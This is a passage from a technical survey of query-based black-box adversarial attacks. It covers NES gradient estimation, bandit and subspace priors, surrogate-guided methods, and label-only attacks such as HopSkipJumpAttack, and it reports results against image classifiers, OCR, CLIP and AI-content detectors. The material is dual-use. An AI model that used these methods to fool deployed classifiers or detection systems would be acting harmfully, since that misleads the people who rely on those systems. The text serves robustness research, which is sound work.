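A random-direction estimator changes all the inputs at once. The program draws a direction u from a standard Gaussian distribution, so each of its d components is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. It then measures the slope along u by a finite difference and multiplies u by that slope. With uᵢ now standing for the i-th random direction, the average over k directions is

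Gaussian: ĝ = (1/k) · Σᵢ [(f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x)) / h] · uᵢ

This takes k + 1 queries. For the bank's model, with gradient (0.3, −0.4), suppose the program draws u₁ = (1, 0.5) and u₂ = (−0.5, 1.5). If h is small, the slopes along them are 0.1 and −0.75. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (0.1, 0.05) and (0.375, −1.125), and the average is about (0.24, −0.54). This average has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true gradient, compared with 0.18 for the estimate from the first direction alone.

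The method recovers each gradient component on average because the terms from the other components cancel. When h is small, the slope along u is approximately u₁g₁ + … + u_d·g_d. Multiplying this by uⱼ gives uⱼ²gⱼ, which averages gⱼ because uⱼ² averages 1, plus d − 1 terms that each contain a product of two different components of u and average 0.

A second version draws directions of length 1, uniformly from the surface of a sphere. The squared components of such a direction average 1/d, so the estimate needs an extra factor of d:

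Sphere: ĝ = (d/k) · Σᵢ [(f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x)) / h] · uᵢ

A Gaussian direction has a length of about √d, so the same h moves the input about √d times as far as it would along a direction of length 1. With d = 268,203 and h = 0.001, a Gaussian perturbation typically changes each value by about 0.001 and moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 0.52.

Either version can use central differences. The Gaussian form then becomes

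Paired: ĝ = (1/k) · Σᵢ [(f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x − h·uᵢ)) / (2h)] · uᵢ

and takes 2k queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reached this formula through natural evolution strategies (NES). This optimization method surrounds the current input with a Gaussian cloud of points and moves the centre to improve the average value of f over the cloud. In an earlier version of their paper, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, show that the result is an average of central differences along random directions.

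The basic NES formula averages f(x + h·u)·u/h without subtracting f(x) from f(x + h·u). Subtracting it would not change the expectation, because u averages to zero, but leaving it in makes the estimate much noisier. If f is about 0.5 and h is 0.001, each direction is multiplied by about 500, while the slopes being estimated are about 0.5 for the bank's model. Pairing each direction with its opposite removes the constant part of f.

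In their 2018 attack on Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 points, using 25 directions and their opposites with h = 0.001. They ran PGD with the signs of the estimate and limited the change in each component to R = 0.05. The attack made the classifier choose a randomly assigned target class for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, enough for 231 estimates. A single forward-difference gradient takes 23 times as many queries as the median attack.

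The 2017 version also covered CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values and a central-difference gradient takes 6,144 queries. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of those images with an average of 4,910 queries. The researchers estimated that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They did not compare NES with ZOO directly, because ZOO minimizes Euclidean distance while their attack limits the change to each pixel.

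### The smoothed function

The Gaussian estimator's expectation is the gradient of a smoothed function:

F(x) = E[f(x + h·u)]

E is the average over all random directions u, so F(x) is the average of f over a Gaussian distribution centered at x. If f is smooth, the gradient of F is the average of f's gradient over the same distribution. The sphere version averages over a solid ball of radius h instead.

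The perturbation size h also determines how much detail the estimate blurs. Suppose f contains a sinusoidal ripple with wavelength λ. Gaussian smoothing multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−2π²h²/λ²). At h = λ/10, 82% of the height remains, but at h = λ/2 less than 1% does. Blurring can help a search if the ripple is only noise, but it also hides real features narrower than h.

Smoothing also rounds off the kinks of ReLU networks. For max(0, x) at x = −0.01 with h = 0.1, the true slope is 0, but the smoothed slope is 0.46, the share of perturbed points that land above 0. Kinks may also make the estimates less reliable. *NATTACK* (2019) found that NES attacks worked better on some networks than on others, and suggests this is probably because estimates are unstable when a network is not smooth.

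Berahas and colleagues bound the distance between the smoothed gradient and the true one:

Gaussian: ‖∇F − g‖ ≤ √d·L·h + √d·e/h

Sphere: ‖∇F − g‖ ≤ L·h + d·e/h

The two bounds are equal when h for the sphere is √d times h for the Gaussian, so that both move the input equally far. If the outputs are exact, this error disappears as h approaches zero. The error from using only k directions remains, and for small k it is much larger.

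### Why the cosine similarity is about √(k/d)

Suppose that h is small and the outputs are exact, so each finite difference equals the slope uᵢ·g. Rotate the axes so that g points along the first one. A Gaussian direction looks the same after rotation, so its first component aᵢ is still a standard Gaussian number, and the slope is ‖g‖·aᵢ. The estimate becomes

ĝ = (‖g‖/k) · Σᵢ aᵢ·uᵢ

The first component of ĝ is ‖g‖ times the average of aᵢ², which is close to ‖g‖. Each of the other d − 1 components is ‖g‖ times an average of k products of independent random numbers, and this average has mean 0 and variance 1/k. The squares of these d − 1 averages add up to about (d − 1)/k, so the part of ĝ perpendicular to g has a length of about ‖g‖·√(d/k).

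The cosine similarity is the length along g divided by the total length:

cos ≈ 1/√(1 + d/k) = √(k/(k + d))

When k is much smaller than d, this is approximately √(k/d). For k = 100 and d = 268,203, it is about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. The next table gives values for the same d.

| Directions k | Queries, paired | Cosine similarity | Length of error vector / length of g |
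|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.010 | 104 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.019 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.061 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 268,203 (d) | 536,406 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 1,072,812 (4d) | 2,145,624 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

When k is small, the estimate ĝ is also about √(d/k) times too long. The 2018 NES paper states a bound that would keep the length of ĝ close to that of g, but the bound holds only for the list of k measured slopes, suitably scaled. The mistake did not affect the attack, which used only the signs of ĝ's entries.

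If the slopes are of similar size, measuring k randomly chosen inputs and setting the other components to zero also gives a cosine similarity of about √(k/d) with the true gradient, so neither approach has an advantage under a Euclidean limit. Under a limit on each component, random directions do much better when queries are few. For example, if a linear function has d = 268,203 slopes of equal size m, moving every input by R in the right direction raises the function by R·m·d. Measuring 100 inputs gives 100 signs, which is enough to obtain 0.04% of that rise. An estimate from 100 Gaussian directions gets only 50.8% of the signs right, but using it to move every input obtains 1.5% of the rise, about 41 times as much.

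This advantage lasts until k is a little over half of d. At k = d, the coordinate method gets every sign right, while the Gaussian estimate gets 84% of them right.

### NES and least squares

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues study how much one can learn about a gradient g from a limited number of queries. They define gradient estimation as finding a unit vector ĝ that maximizes the expected inner product E[ĝ·g], so only the direction of the estimate matters, not its length.

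Each finite difference gives one linear equation, aᵢ·g = yᵢ, where aᵢ is the direction and yᵢ the measured slope. With k directions, the equations together are A·g = y, where A is a matrix with the directions as its rows. If k is smaller than d, infinitely many vectors satisfy them. The least-squares method picks the shortest one. Writing Aᵀ for the transpose of A, the two estimates are

Least squares: ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

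NES (up to scale): ĝ = Aᵀy

The two estimates differ only through AAᵀ, the k by k matrix of inner products between the directions. If we scale the directions to a length of about 1, the diagonal entries are close to 1. The other entries are typically around 1/√d in size, or 0.002 for Inception v3, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. When k is much smaller than d, AAᵀ is therefore close to the identity matrix and the estimates are nearly equal.

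Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove a version of this. With probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of g with the least-squares estimate exceeds the one with the NES estimate by at most a constant times

√((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖²

The bound is too loose to establish the result at realistic sizes. For k = 100 and d = 300,000, the researchers calculate a maximum difference of 1.25·‖g‖², but the least-squares inner product can never exceed ‖g‖² and is typically about 0.0003·‖g‖². The eigenvalues of AAᵀ provide better support. With 100 directions and Inception v3's d, they typically lie within about 4% of 1, so the two inner products differ by at most about 4%.

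Least squares is hard to improve on without prior knowledge of the gradient. Measuring k slopes reveals only the part of g that lies in the space spanned by the k directions. If g is equally likely to point anywhere, that part contains on average k/d of g's squared length. The average cosine similarity therefore cannot exceed √(k/d), however the program processes the slopes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that attackers can do better only by using prior knowledge, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

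Solving the equations and taking the NES average stop being nearly equivalent as k approaches d. With d independent directions and exact slopes, solving the equations gives the whole gradient, while the NES average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to it.

### How many directions an accurate estimate needs

Berahas and colleagues argue against averaging over random directions. They calculate how many directions guarantee an error vector at most θ times as long as g. Finite differences need d directions. The random estimators also have a probability δ of failing. For large d, the numbers are approximately:

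| Estimator | Directions that suffice | With θ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, d = 268,203 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward or central differences | d | 268,203 |
| Gaussian, forward | 9d/(δθ²) + 3d/(16δ) | 97 million |
| Sphere, forward | (6/θ² + 4/(3θ) + 3/8) · d · ln((d + 1)/δ) | 107 million |

All of these assume that the gradient is long enough compared with the output error. The last two rows are upper bounds, and the researchers regard the Gaussian bound's dependence on δ as too pessimistic. They therefore also look for a number that is necessary. For a linear function with exact outputs, they prove that Gaussian directions fail with probability at least δ unless

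k > (1 − 2√δ)·(d + 1)/θ²

This holds for d of at least 15 and δ below 1/4. With the values in the table, k must exceed about 394,000, or 1.5d. The derivation of the cosine similarity suggests that a more realistic figure for θ = 0.5 is about 4d directions, because the squared length of the error vector averages (d + 1)/k times that of g. In a simulation with 32 inputs and 128 directions (4d), the error was below half the gradient's length in only about half of the trials.

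The researchers then compared the estimators at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions. The next table gives the share of estimates with an error below half the length of the gradient. The last column gives this share when each output had a random error of up to 0.0001, using the best of four values of h.

| Estimator | Directions | Exact outputs, h = 10⁻⁸ | Noisy outputs, best h |
|---|---|---|---|
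| Forward differences | d | 98.6% | 59.0% |
| Central differences | d | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation | d | 98.2% | 38.1% |
| Gaussian, forward | d | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian, forward | 4d | 51.7% | 32.7% |
| Gaussian, forward | 8d | 86.9% | 62.6% |
| Sphere, paired | 4d | 71.5% | 64.2% |
| Sphere, paired | 8d | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Paired estimates on the sphere with 8d directions were about as reliable as central differences, but took 16d queries instead of 2d. When outputs are exact, the sphere does better than Gaussian directions at 4d because its average squared error, relative to ‖g‖², is (d − 1)/(4d) rather than (d + 1)/(4d). These values are just below and just above the 1/4 that θ = 0.5 allows, so the difference matters mainly when d is small.

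Interpolation also measured slopes along d random directions, but it solved the equations for the gradient instead of averaging. With exact outputs it succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the Gaussian average, so the loss of accuracy comes from averaging rather than from the random directions. Interpolation did poorly with noisy outputs because some random directions are nearly dependent on each other, and solving for the gradient then magnifies the noise. Choosing random directions that are perpendicular and of length 1 avoids both problems, and Berahas and colleagues prove the same error bound for this method as for forward differences.

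They also object that gradient estimates that use few queries may not reduce the total number of queries in a search. In an earlier analysis of a method with one random direction per step, the steps had to be d times smaller than with an accurate gradient, so the search needed d times as many steps, which cancels the saving in queries per step.

However, an attack may not need an accurate gradient. The d-fold increase in queries applies to a search that must approach a minimum, whereas an attack can stop as soon as the label changes. Chen and colleagues had already made the point about gradient accuracy for ZOO, noting that FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. The NES attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with estimates from 25 directions, which have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the true gradient g. Even if we rescale such an estimate to the best possible length, its error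 vector is more than 99.9% as long as g, so it fails any useful version of the θ test. Both sides can be right, because the accuracy of a gradient estimate is a different measure from the success of a search that uses it.

Berahas and colleagues also found that random directions helped in some reinforcement learning tasks, where a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. The search with forward differences did poorly in these tasks. They attribute this to local optima, which random directions helped the search escape. Interpolation along random perpendicular directions did better than Gaussian averaging in these tasks, so the result favours random directions but not averaging.

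### Recent uses

Researchers still use the paired Gaussian estimator to test new kinds of models. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) combines it with PGD for one of the attacks on a type of network that learns the shape of its activation functions. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns images of document pages into text.

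The attacker in the 2026 study sees only the text, with no scores, so Sun and colleagues measure how similar the output is to a reference text. The similarity is 2M divided by the combined length of the two texts, where M is the total number of characters in their matching blocks. It is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. An untargeted attack lowers the similarity to the original transcription, and a targeted attack raises the similarity to a text the attacker has chosen.

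Since the output changes only by whole characters, this similarity is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The estimator can still give useful values because it estimates the gradient of the smoothed function, which averages over many jumps.

The perturbation must also be large enough to survive image compression, because the attack saves each image as an 8-bit JPEG before passing it to the model. The NES attack's h = 0.001 would be too small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, rounding to 8 bits removes any change below about 0.002, so a Gaussian perturbation with h = 0.001 would alter only about 5% of the values in an 8-bit image, even before JPEG compression. Sun and colleagues therefore call for a larger h.

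The researchers stress that each step takes 2k + 1 queries regardless of image size, but for a fixed k the estimate becomes less accurate as the image grows. For a page with three million values, 100 directions give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.006, even for a smooth function with exact outputs.

Some demonstration pages produced severe failures, including repeated and cut-off text. In the formal pilot, however, none of the nine completed untargeted attacks lowered the similarity to the threshold of 0.05, and the targeted attacks did not achieve controlled rewriting. The pilot does not show whether inaccurate gradient estimates kept the attacks from succeeding, because the strict threshold and the jumps in the similarity also make the task harder.

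## Using prior knowledge of the gradient to save queries

Attackers can exceed the √(k/d) limit if they already know something about the gradient. They can use the estimate from the previous step of the attack, the similarity of neighbouring pixels, or the gradient of a second model whose weights they can read. Such knowledge, called a prior, can reduce the number of queries several-fold, but it can make the estimate worse if it does not fit the model under attack.

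The √(k/d) limit assumes that g is equally likely to point in any direction. An attacker who knows that some directions probably lie closer to g can measure slopes along those and, on average, learn more of g from the same number of queries. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested two priors of this kind.

### Successive steps and neighbouring pixels

The first prior is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they remained correlated at much larger step sizes.

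An attacker has only an estimate of the previous gradient. If that estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.01 with the previous gradient, and the previous gradient has a similarity of 0.9 with the new one, the estimate has a similarity of about 0.009 with the new gradient. It is still useful, because the errors of successive estimates are independent and partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. Suppose the similarity between gradients falls to 0.9² after two steps, 0.9³ after three, and so on. The best weighted average of all past estimates is then as accurate as a single estimate from 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 times as many directions, which raises the cosine similarity by a factor of about 2.3.

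The other prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average, separately for each colour. The averaged gradients had a relatively high cosine similarity with the originals, even when the tiles were large. Using one value for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels reduces the number of values to estimate by a factor of 36.

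### The bandit method

Ilyas and colleagues combined both priors in a method based on bandit optimisation, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient, which starts at zero. Each step takes two queries:

1. Draw a random direction u with one value per tile, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Query x + h·(v + b·u) and x + h·(v − b·u), where b sets how far the program explores around its guess.
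3. Add to v a multiple of u that is proportional to the first loss minus the second.
4. Move x in the direction of v.

(The pseudocode in the paper has the opposite sign in the third step, which would turn v away from the gradient.)

For small h, the difference between the two losses is about 2hb times the slope along u, whatever v is. Each step therefore adds a paired estimate from a single direction to a running total. The program keeps this total as x moves, whereas NES discards its estimate after every step. When the limit applies to each component, the method uses a different update that keeps every component of v between −1 and 1.

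The 2018 experiments attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 photographs, with at most 10,000 queries for each. These are the results under a limit on each component:

| Method | Failures | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

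The averages in the third column cover different sets of images. On the images that NES solved, the bandit with the time prior alone needed 30% fewer queries than NES. Its average is higher because it also includes harder images on which NES failed. Under a Euclidean limit, the two priors together reduced the failure rate from 34.4% to 15.5%.

A later comparison was less favourable to the bandit. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) ran both methods under a Euclidean limit. On Inception v3, the bandit with both priors averaged 874 queries, against 1,718 for NES, and succeeded slightly more often. On VGG-16, another image classifier, it again needed far fewer queries but succeeded on only 94.9% of images, compared with 98.7% for NES.

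### Searching a subspace

Tiles are one way to restrict the search to a subspace, meaning all the changes that an attacker can build from m chosen patterns. Let r be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace, and let g_S be that part of the gradient. The rest of g is perpendicular to every direction u in the subspace, so the slope along u is

u·g = u·g_S

The program therefore faces the original problem with m unknowns instead of d. For k below m, its estimate has a cosine similarity of about √(k/m) with g_S. The cosine similarity between g_S and g is √r. Because the estimate lies inside the subspace, the two values multiply:

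cos ≈ √(r·k/m)

This is better than √(k/d) only if r is greater than m/d, meaning that the subspace contains a larger fraction of the gradient than of the dimensions. No number of queries can raise the cosine similarity above √r.

For an image classifier with d = 268,203, a grid of 50 by 50 tiles in three colours has m = 7,500 dimensions. If the grid holds 40% of the gradient's squared length, 100 directions give a cosine similarity of √(0.4 × 100/7,500) = 0.073, compared with 0.019 in the full space. Reaching 0.073 in the full space would take 14 times as many directions. The grid would still be useful if it held only 3% of the squared length, but the cosine similarity could then not exceed 0.17, however many directions were used.

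The same idea fails on the bank's model, where the gradient g is (0.3, −0.4). Treating income and debt as one tile leaves a single direction, (0.71, 0.71), along which the slope is −0.07. The estimate is then (−0.05, −0.05), which wrongly implies that a higher income lowers the chance of approval. The tile direction accounts for half of the dimensions but only 2% of the squared length of g. The estimate's cosine similarity with g is 0.14, while a single random direction typically gives about 0.7. A tile prior is not justified here because neighbouring fields on a form need not have similar effects.

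### Linear, nonlinear and progressive-scale projections

A projection turns a short list of m numbers into a full-size perturbation. Enlarging a small image is a linear projection. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyses projections for attacks with label access, which the next section explains. When the patterns are perpendicular and the model is linear near x, the paper's upper and lower bounds coincide at √(r·k/m) times a constant between 0.64 and 1. Curvature lowers the lower bound.

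Li and colleagues also tried nonlinear projections. They trained three kinds of generative network on gradients from five other models to turn random inputs into perturbations that resemble gradients. They prove that if the attacked function is curved, some nonlinear projection has a higher lower bound than a given linear one. However, they construct this projection from the attacked function itself, which an attacker does not know.

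The measured cosine similarities were low for every projection, reaching at most roughly 0.03 on ImageNet, 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 on MNIST and 0.2 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. On CelebA, where the gradients have a simple pattern, one of the networks, a generative adversarial network (GAN), got as close to the target image in a few hundred queries as the attack without a projection did in over 10,000. On more complex gradients, the GAN stopped improving early, which Li and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

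A smaller subspace needs fewer queries but holds less of the gradient, so the choice of m is a trade-off. In *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) derive a lower bound on the cosine similarity equal to √r times a factor that falls as m grows and rises with k. The bound describes the trade-off but gives little information about the actual cosine similarity. For a 28 by 28 colour image (m = 2,352), a projection that treats all directions equally and a 10% chance of failure, the bound is negative unless k exceeds about 14 million, whereas the attacks used 100 directions per step.

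Zhang and colleagues therefore chose m by experiment. They started with a 7 by 7 image and kept doubling the resolution until attacks on ten pairs of validation images stopped improving. The best size was 28 by 28 on all four datasets, and 56 by 56 for a commercial service that compares faces. They also found that the gradients were concentrated in low frequencies, meaning they varied smoothly across the image, which explains why coarse images work.

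The next table gives the share of attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier that succeeded within 2,000 queries. Each value comes from 50 pairs of images, so each pair accounts for two percentage points.

| Dataset | No projection | Best linear projection | Better of two autoencoders | Progressive scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2% | 60% | 58% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| CelebA | 20% | 80% | 46% | 90% |
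| ImageNet | 24% | 54% | 44% | 54% |

Using any projection gives most of the gain. The progressive-scale attack also uses a trained GAN, whose perturbations tend to point towards the true gradient, so its lead over the linear projections is not due to scale alone. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results probably overstate the query savings at normal image sizes, because the researchers first enlarged those images to 224 by 224. The best size for MNIST, 28 by 28, is the images' original resolution.

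### Borrowing the gradient of another model

A surrogate is a model that does a similar task to the black-box model and whose internals the attacker can access. The attacker can compute its gradient without querying the black-box model. Let p be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine similarity between p and the true gradient g.

Since k random directions give a cosine similarity of about √(k/d), a surrogate is worth about c²·d directions. For Inception v3, a surrogate with c = 0.05 is worth about 670 directions, even though it is almost perpendicular to g. If the attacker measures the slope along p and along k random directions perpendicular to it, the squared cosine similarities add up:

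cos² ≈ c² + (1 − c²)·k/d

Cheng and colleagues mix the two sources differently, by tilting every random direction towards the surrogate:

uᵢ = √w·p + √(1 − w)·zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a random unit vector perpendicular to p, and w is a weight between 0 (ignore the surrogate) and 1 (use only the surrogate). The program measures the slope along each uᵢ and averages as usual.

The best weight depends on c, k and d. Cheng and colleagues derive it exactly:

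- If c² is at most 1/(d + 2k − 2), then w = 0.
- If c² is at least (2k − 1)/(d + 2k − 2), then w = 1, and the program takes p as its estimate without querying any random directions.
- Between these values, w = (1 − c²)(c²(d + 2k − 2) − 1) / (2c²dk − c⁴d(d + 2k − 2) − 1).

For Inception v3 with k = 50, the program mixes the sources only when c is between about 0.002 and 0.019. At c = 0.01, the best weight is 0.013 and the estimate's cosine similarity is about 0.0146, up from 0.0137 without the surrogate. Measuring the slope along p separately would give about 0.017, so tilting the directions does not make full use of the surrogate. In *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022) added a version that keeps the random directions unchanged and takes a weighted average of p and the ordinary estimate.

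To set the weight, the program must estimate c, which equals p·g/‖g‖. One finite difference along p gives p·g. The length of g comes from slopes along S random directions of length 1, whose squares average ‖g‖²/d:

‖g‖ ≈ √((d/S) · Σ slope²)

Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat the measurement every ten steps. The typical error is about 22% for any d, because the program estimates one number instead of d numbers.

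A surrogate that points the wrong way does little harm if the attacker measures c. When the slope along p is negative, the program reverses p, so a surrogate with c = −0.05 is as useful as one with c = 0.05. A surrogate perpendicular to g is useless, but the program gives it zero weight and wastes only the queries used to measure c.

A fixed weight is riskier than a calculated one because it can make an attack take more queries than using no surrogate at all. Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs, using the classifier ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Plain random directions took 1,309 queries on average, and the calculated weight reduced this to 745. With tiles added, the average was 910 queries without the surrogate, 649 with the calculated weight and 1,047 with a fixed weight of 0.5. The surrogate's gradient also became less similar to the true one as the attack went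 on, so no single weight suits a whole attack.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes two attacks, LeBA and Simulator, that keep updating a surrogate with the black-box model's outputs. *TIGA* (2026), an attack on detectors of AI-generated content, uses directions tilted toward the surrogate's gradient but also explores perpendicular to it, to correct for differences between the surrogate and the black-box model.

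### Surrogates in label-only attacks

Recent work uses surrogate models to attack classifiers that return only a label. These attacks search for the direction in which the distance from the original image to a misclassified point is shortest. Finding the exact distance in a given direction takes a binary search, but a single query shows whether a small change of direction makes it longer or shorter. Sign-OPT, an earlier attack, uses only the sign of this change, along k random directions.

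*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds surrogates in two ways. Prior-Sign-OPT treats the surrogate's gradient as one more direction and records only the sign of the slope along it. Prior-OPT combines the random directions into one vector using their signs, then measures exact slopes along that vector and along each surrogate gradient. This takes a few more binary searches but weights each surrogate by its quality.

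For one surrogate, with k counting the surrogate and the random directions together, the paper derives these averages:

Sign-OPT: E[cos²] = (2(k − 1)/π + 1)/d

Prior-OPT: E[cos²] = c² + (1 − c²)·(2(k − 2)/π + 1)/(d − 1)

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) with k = 200.

| Surrogate's cosine similarity c | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
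| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

Prior-Sign-OPT gives even an excellent surrogate no more weight than a random direction. In this example, it does worse than using no surrogate once c reaches 0.612. Prior-OPT improves on Sign-OPT whenever c² exceeds about 2/(πd), which means c above about 0.002 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

These formulas compare estimates from the same number of directions and do not include Prior-OPT's extra queries. In the attacks themselves, using a surrogate did not always help. After 10,000 queries against a vision transformer (ViT), Sign-OPT had reduced the average Euclidean length of the change to the image to 4.57. Prior-OPT had reduced it only to 5.20 when its surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, whose design is closer to the target's, lowered Prior-OPT's average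 to 3.61.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds momentum, which carries information from one step to the next, as the bandit's running guess does. The paper's attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector that accumulates past estimates, moves the current search direction part of the way towards that vector, and estimates the gradient at the resulting point.

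The estimates added to the accumulated vector must equal g on average. Projecting g onto the estimated direction gives a vector that is on average too short by the factor E[cos²], so the program divides the vector by this factor, using the Sign-OPT formula above. With d = 268,203 and k = 200, this multiplies the vector by about 2,100. For an idealised version of the attack on a smooth convex function, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the minimum shrinks as 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT. The distance to a neural network's decision boundary is generally not convex, so the guarantee may not apply to real attacks.

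PARS-OPT adds surrogates to ARS-OPT. The suffix "-S" marks versions that draw random directions from a subspace of 56 by 56 colour images. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the change for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Lower values are better.

| Attack | Priors | Inception v4, untargeted | Swin Transformer, untargeted | Inception v4, targeted | Swin Transformer, targeted |
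|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| Prior-OPT | two surrogates | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | momentum | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| PARS-OPT | momentum, two surrogates | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | momentum, subspace | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT-S | all three | 3.45 | 3.85 | 8.33 | 4.80 |

In untargeted attacks, surrogates with momentum gave the best results, although a subspace without a surrogate came close. In targeted attacks, the subspace did much better than the surrogates, and adding surrogates to it made the results worse. One likely reason is that the direction leading to the target class in the black-box model may not lead to that class in the surrogate. The 2025 paper handles this by choosing a different target class for the surrogate, so the surrogate's gradient may point towards the wrong class.

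Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using untargeted attacks of 10,000 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. With two surrogates, Prior-OPT succeeded on 73.4% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%, so the surrogates accounted for most of the improvement.

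## Estimating the gradient direction from labels alone

Attackers who see only labels can estimate the direction of the gradient if they start from a point on the decision boundary, where the label changes. Each query shows which side of the boundary a small step from that point lands on. To match an estimate made from scores, attackers need about 1.57 times as many random directions, plus the queries to find the boundary.

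### What a label reveals at the boundary

We can take a finite difference of a label by encoding it as a number φ, which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. For almost every input x, the point x + h·u has the same label as x, so the finite difference is exactly 0. If the decision boundary lies between the two points, the finite difference is 2/h or −2/h, which depends on h and not on the slope of any score.

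The bank's applicant at (0.5, 0.4) has a 0.51 probability of approval, and the bank approves above 0.5. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.02 away, at (0.488, 0.416). From there, a small move (v₁, v₂) leads to "approve" if 0.3v₁ − 0.4v₂ is positive and "refuse" if negative. The label therefore gives the sign of the slope along any direction the program tries. Enough of these signs determine the direction of the gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary, but not its length, since a model with scores twice as steep would return the same labels.

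### HopSkipJumpAttack

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built an attack on this idea. It starts from the original image and any image that the classifier gets wrong, such as the original mixed with random noise. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Bisect the line between the two images: query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Take the end with the wrong label as x.
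2. Draw k random directions uᵢ of length 1, query every x + h·uᵢ, and record the signs φᵢ.
3. Subtract the mean sign φ̄ from each sign and average the directions with the resulting weights: ĝ = (1/(k − 1)) · Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)·uᵢ
4. Move x along ĝ, halving the step until the classifier gets the new point wrong.

Let S be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. S is zero on the boundary and positive wherever the attack succeeds. In this section, g is the gradient of S. For the bank, with "approve" as the correct label, S = 1 − 2f and g = (−0.6, 0.8).

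Suppose the program is at (0.488, 0.416) and tries the two directions from the earlier example, (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The first leads to "approve" (−1) and the second to "refuse" (+1). The estimate is (−1.5, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with g. With scores, the same two directions gave 0.97.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, the untargeted version of HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median Euclidean distance of 2.30 from the original after 5,000 queries. The Boundary Attack, a random walk along the boundary, reached 31.95. HopSkipJumpAttack also worked on a random forest that first turned every pixel into 0 or 1, a model with no useful gradient to compute.

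Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges, but the proof assumes that the search uses the true gradient. It also requires steps that shrink faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of iterations, whereas the attack's steps shrink at exactly that rate.

### How far to move from the boundary

Curvature makes some of the signs wrong. S(x + h·u) differs from h·(g·u) by at most L·h²/2, so the sign is certain to be right only when the slope g·u is larger than L·h/2 in size. Directions with smaller slopes form a doubtful band. Chen and colleagues bound its effect on the cosine similarity:

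cos ≥ 1 − 9·L²·h²·d²/(8·‖g‖²)

This bound applies to the expected estimate, which is the average over infinitely many directions. It excludes the random error from using only k directions, which is usually far larger.

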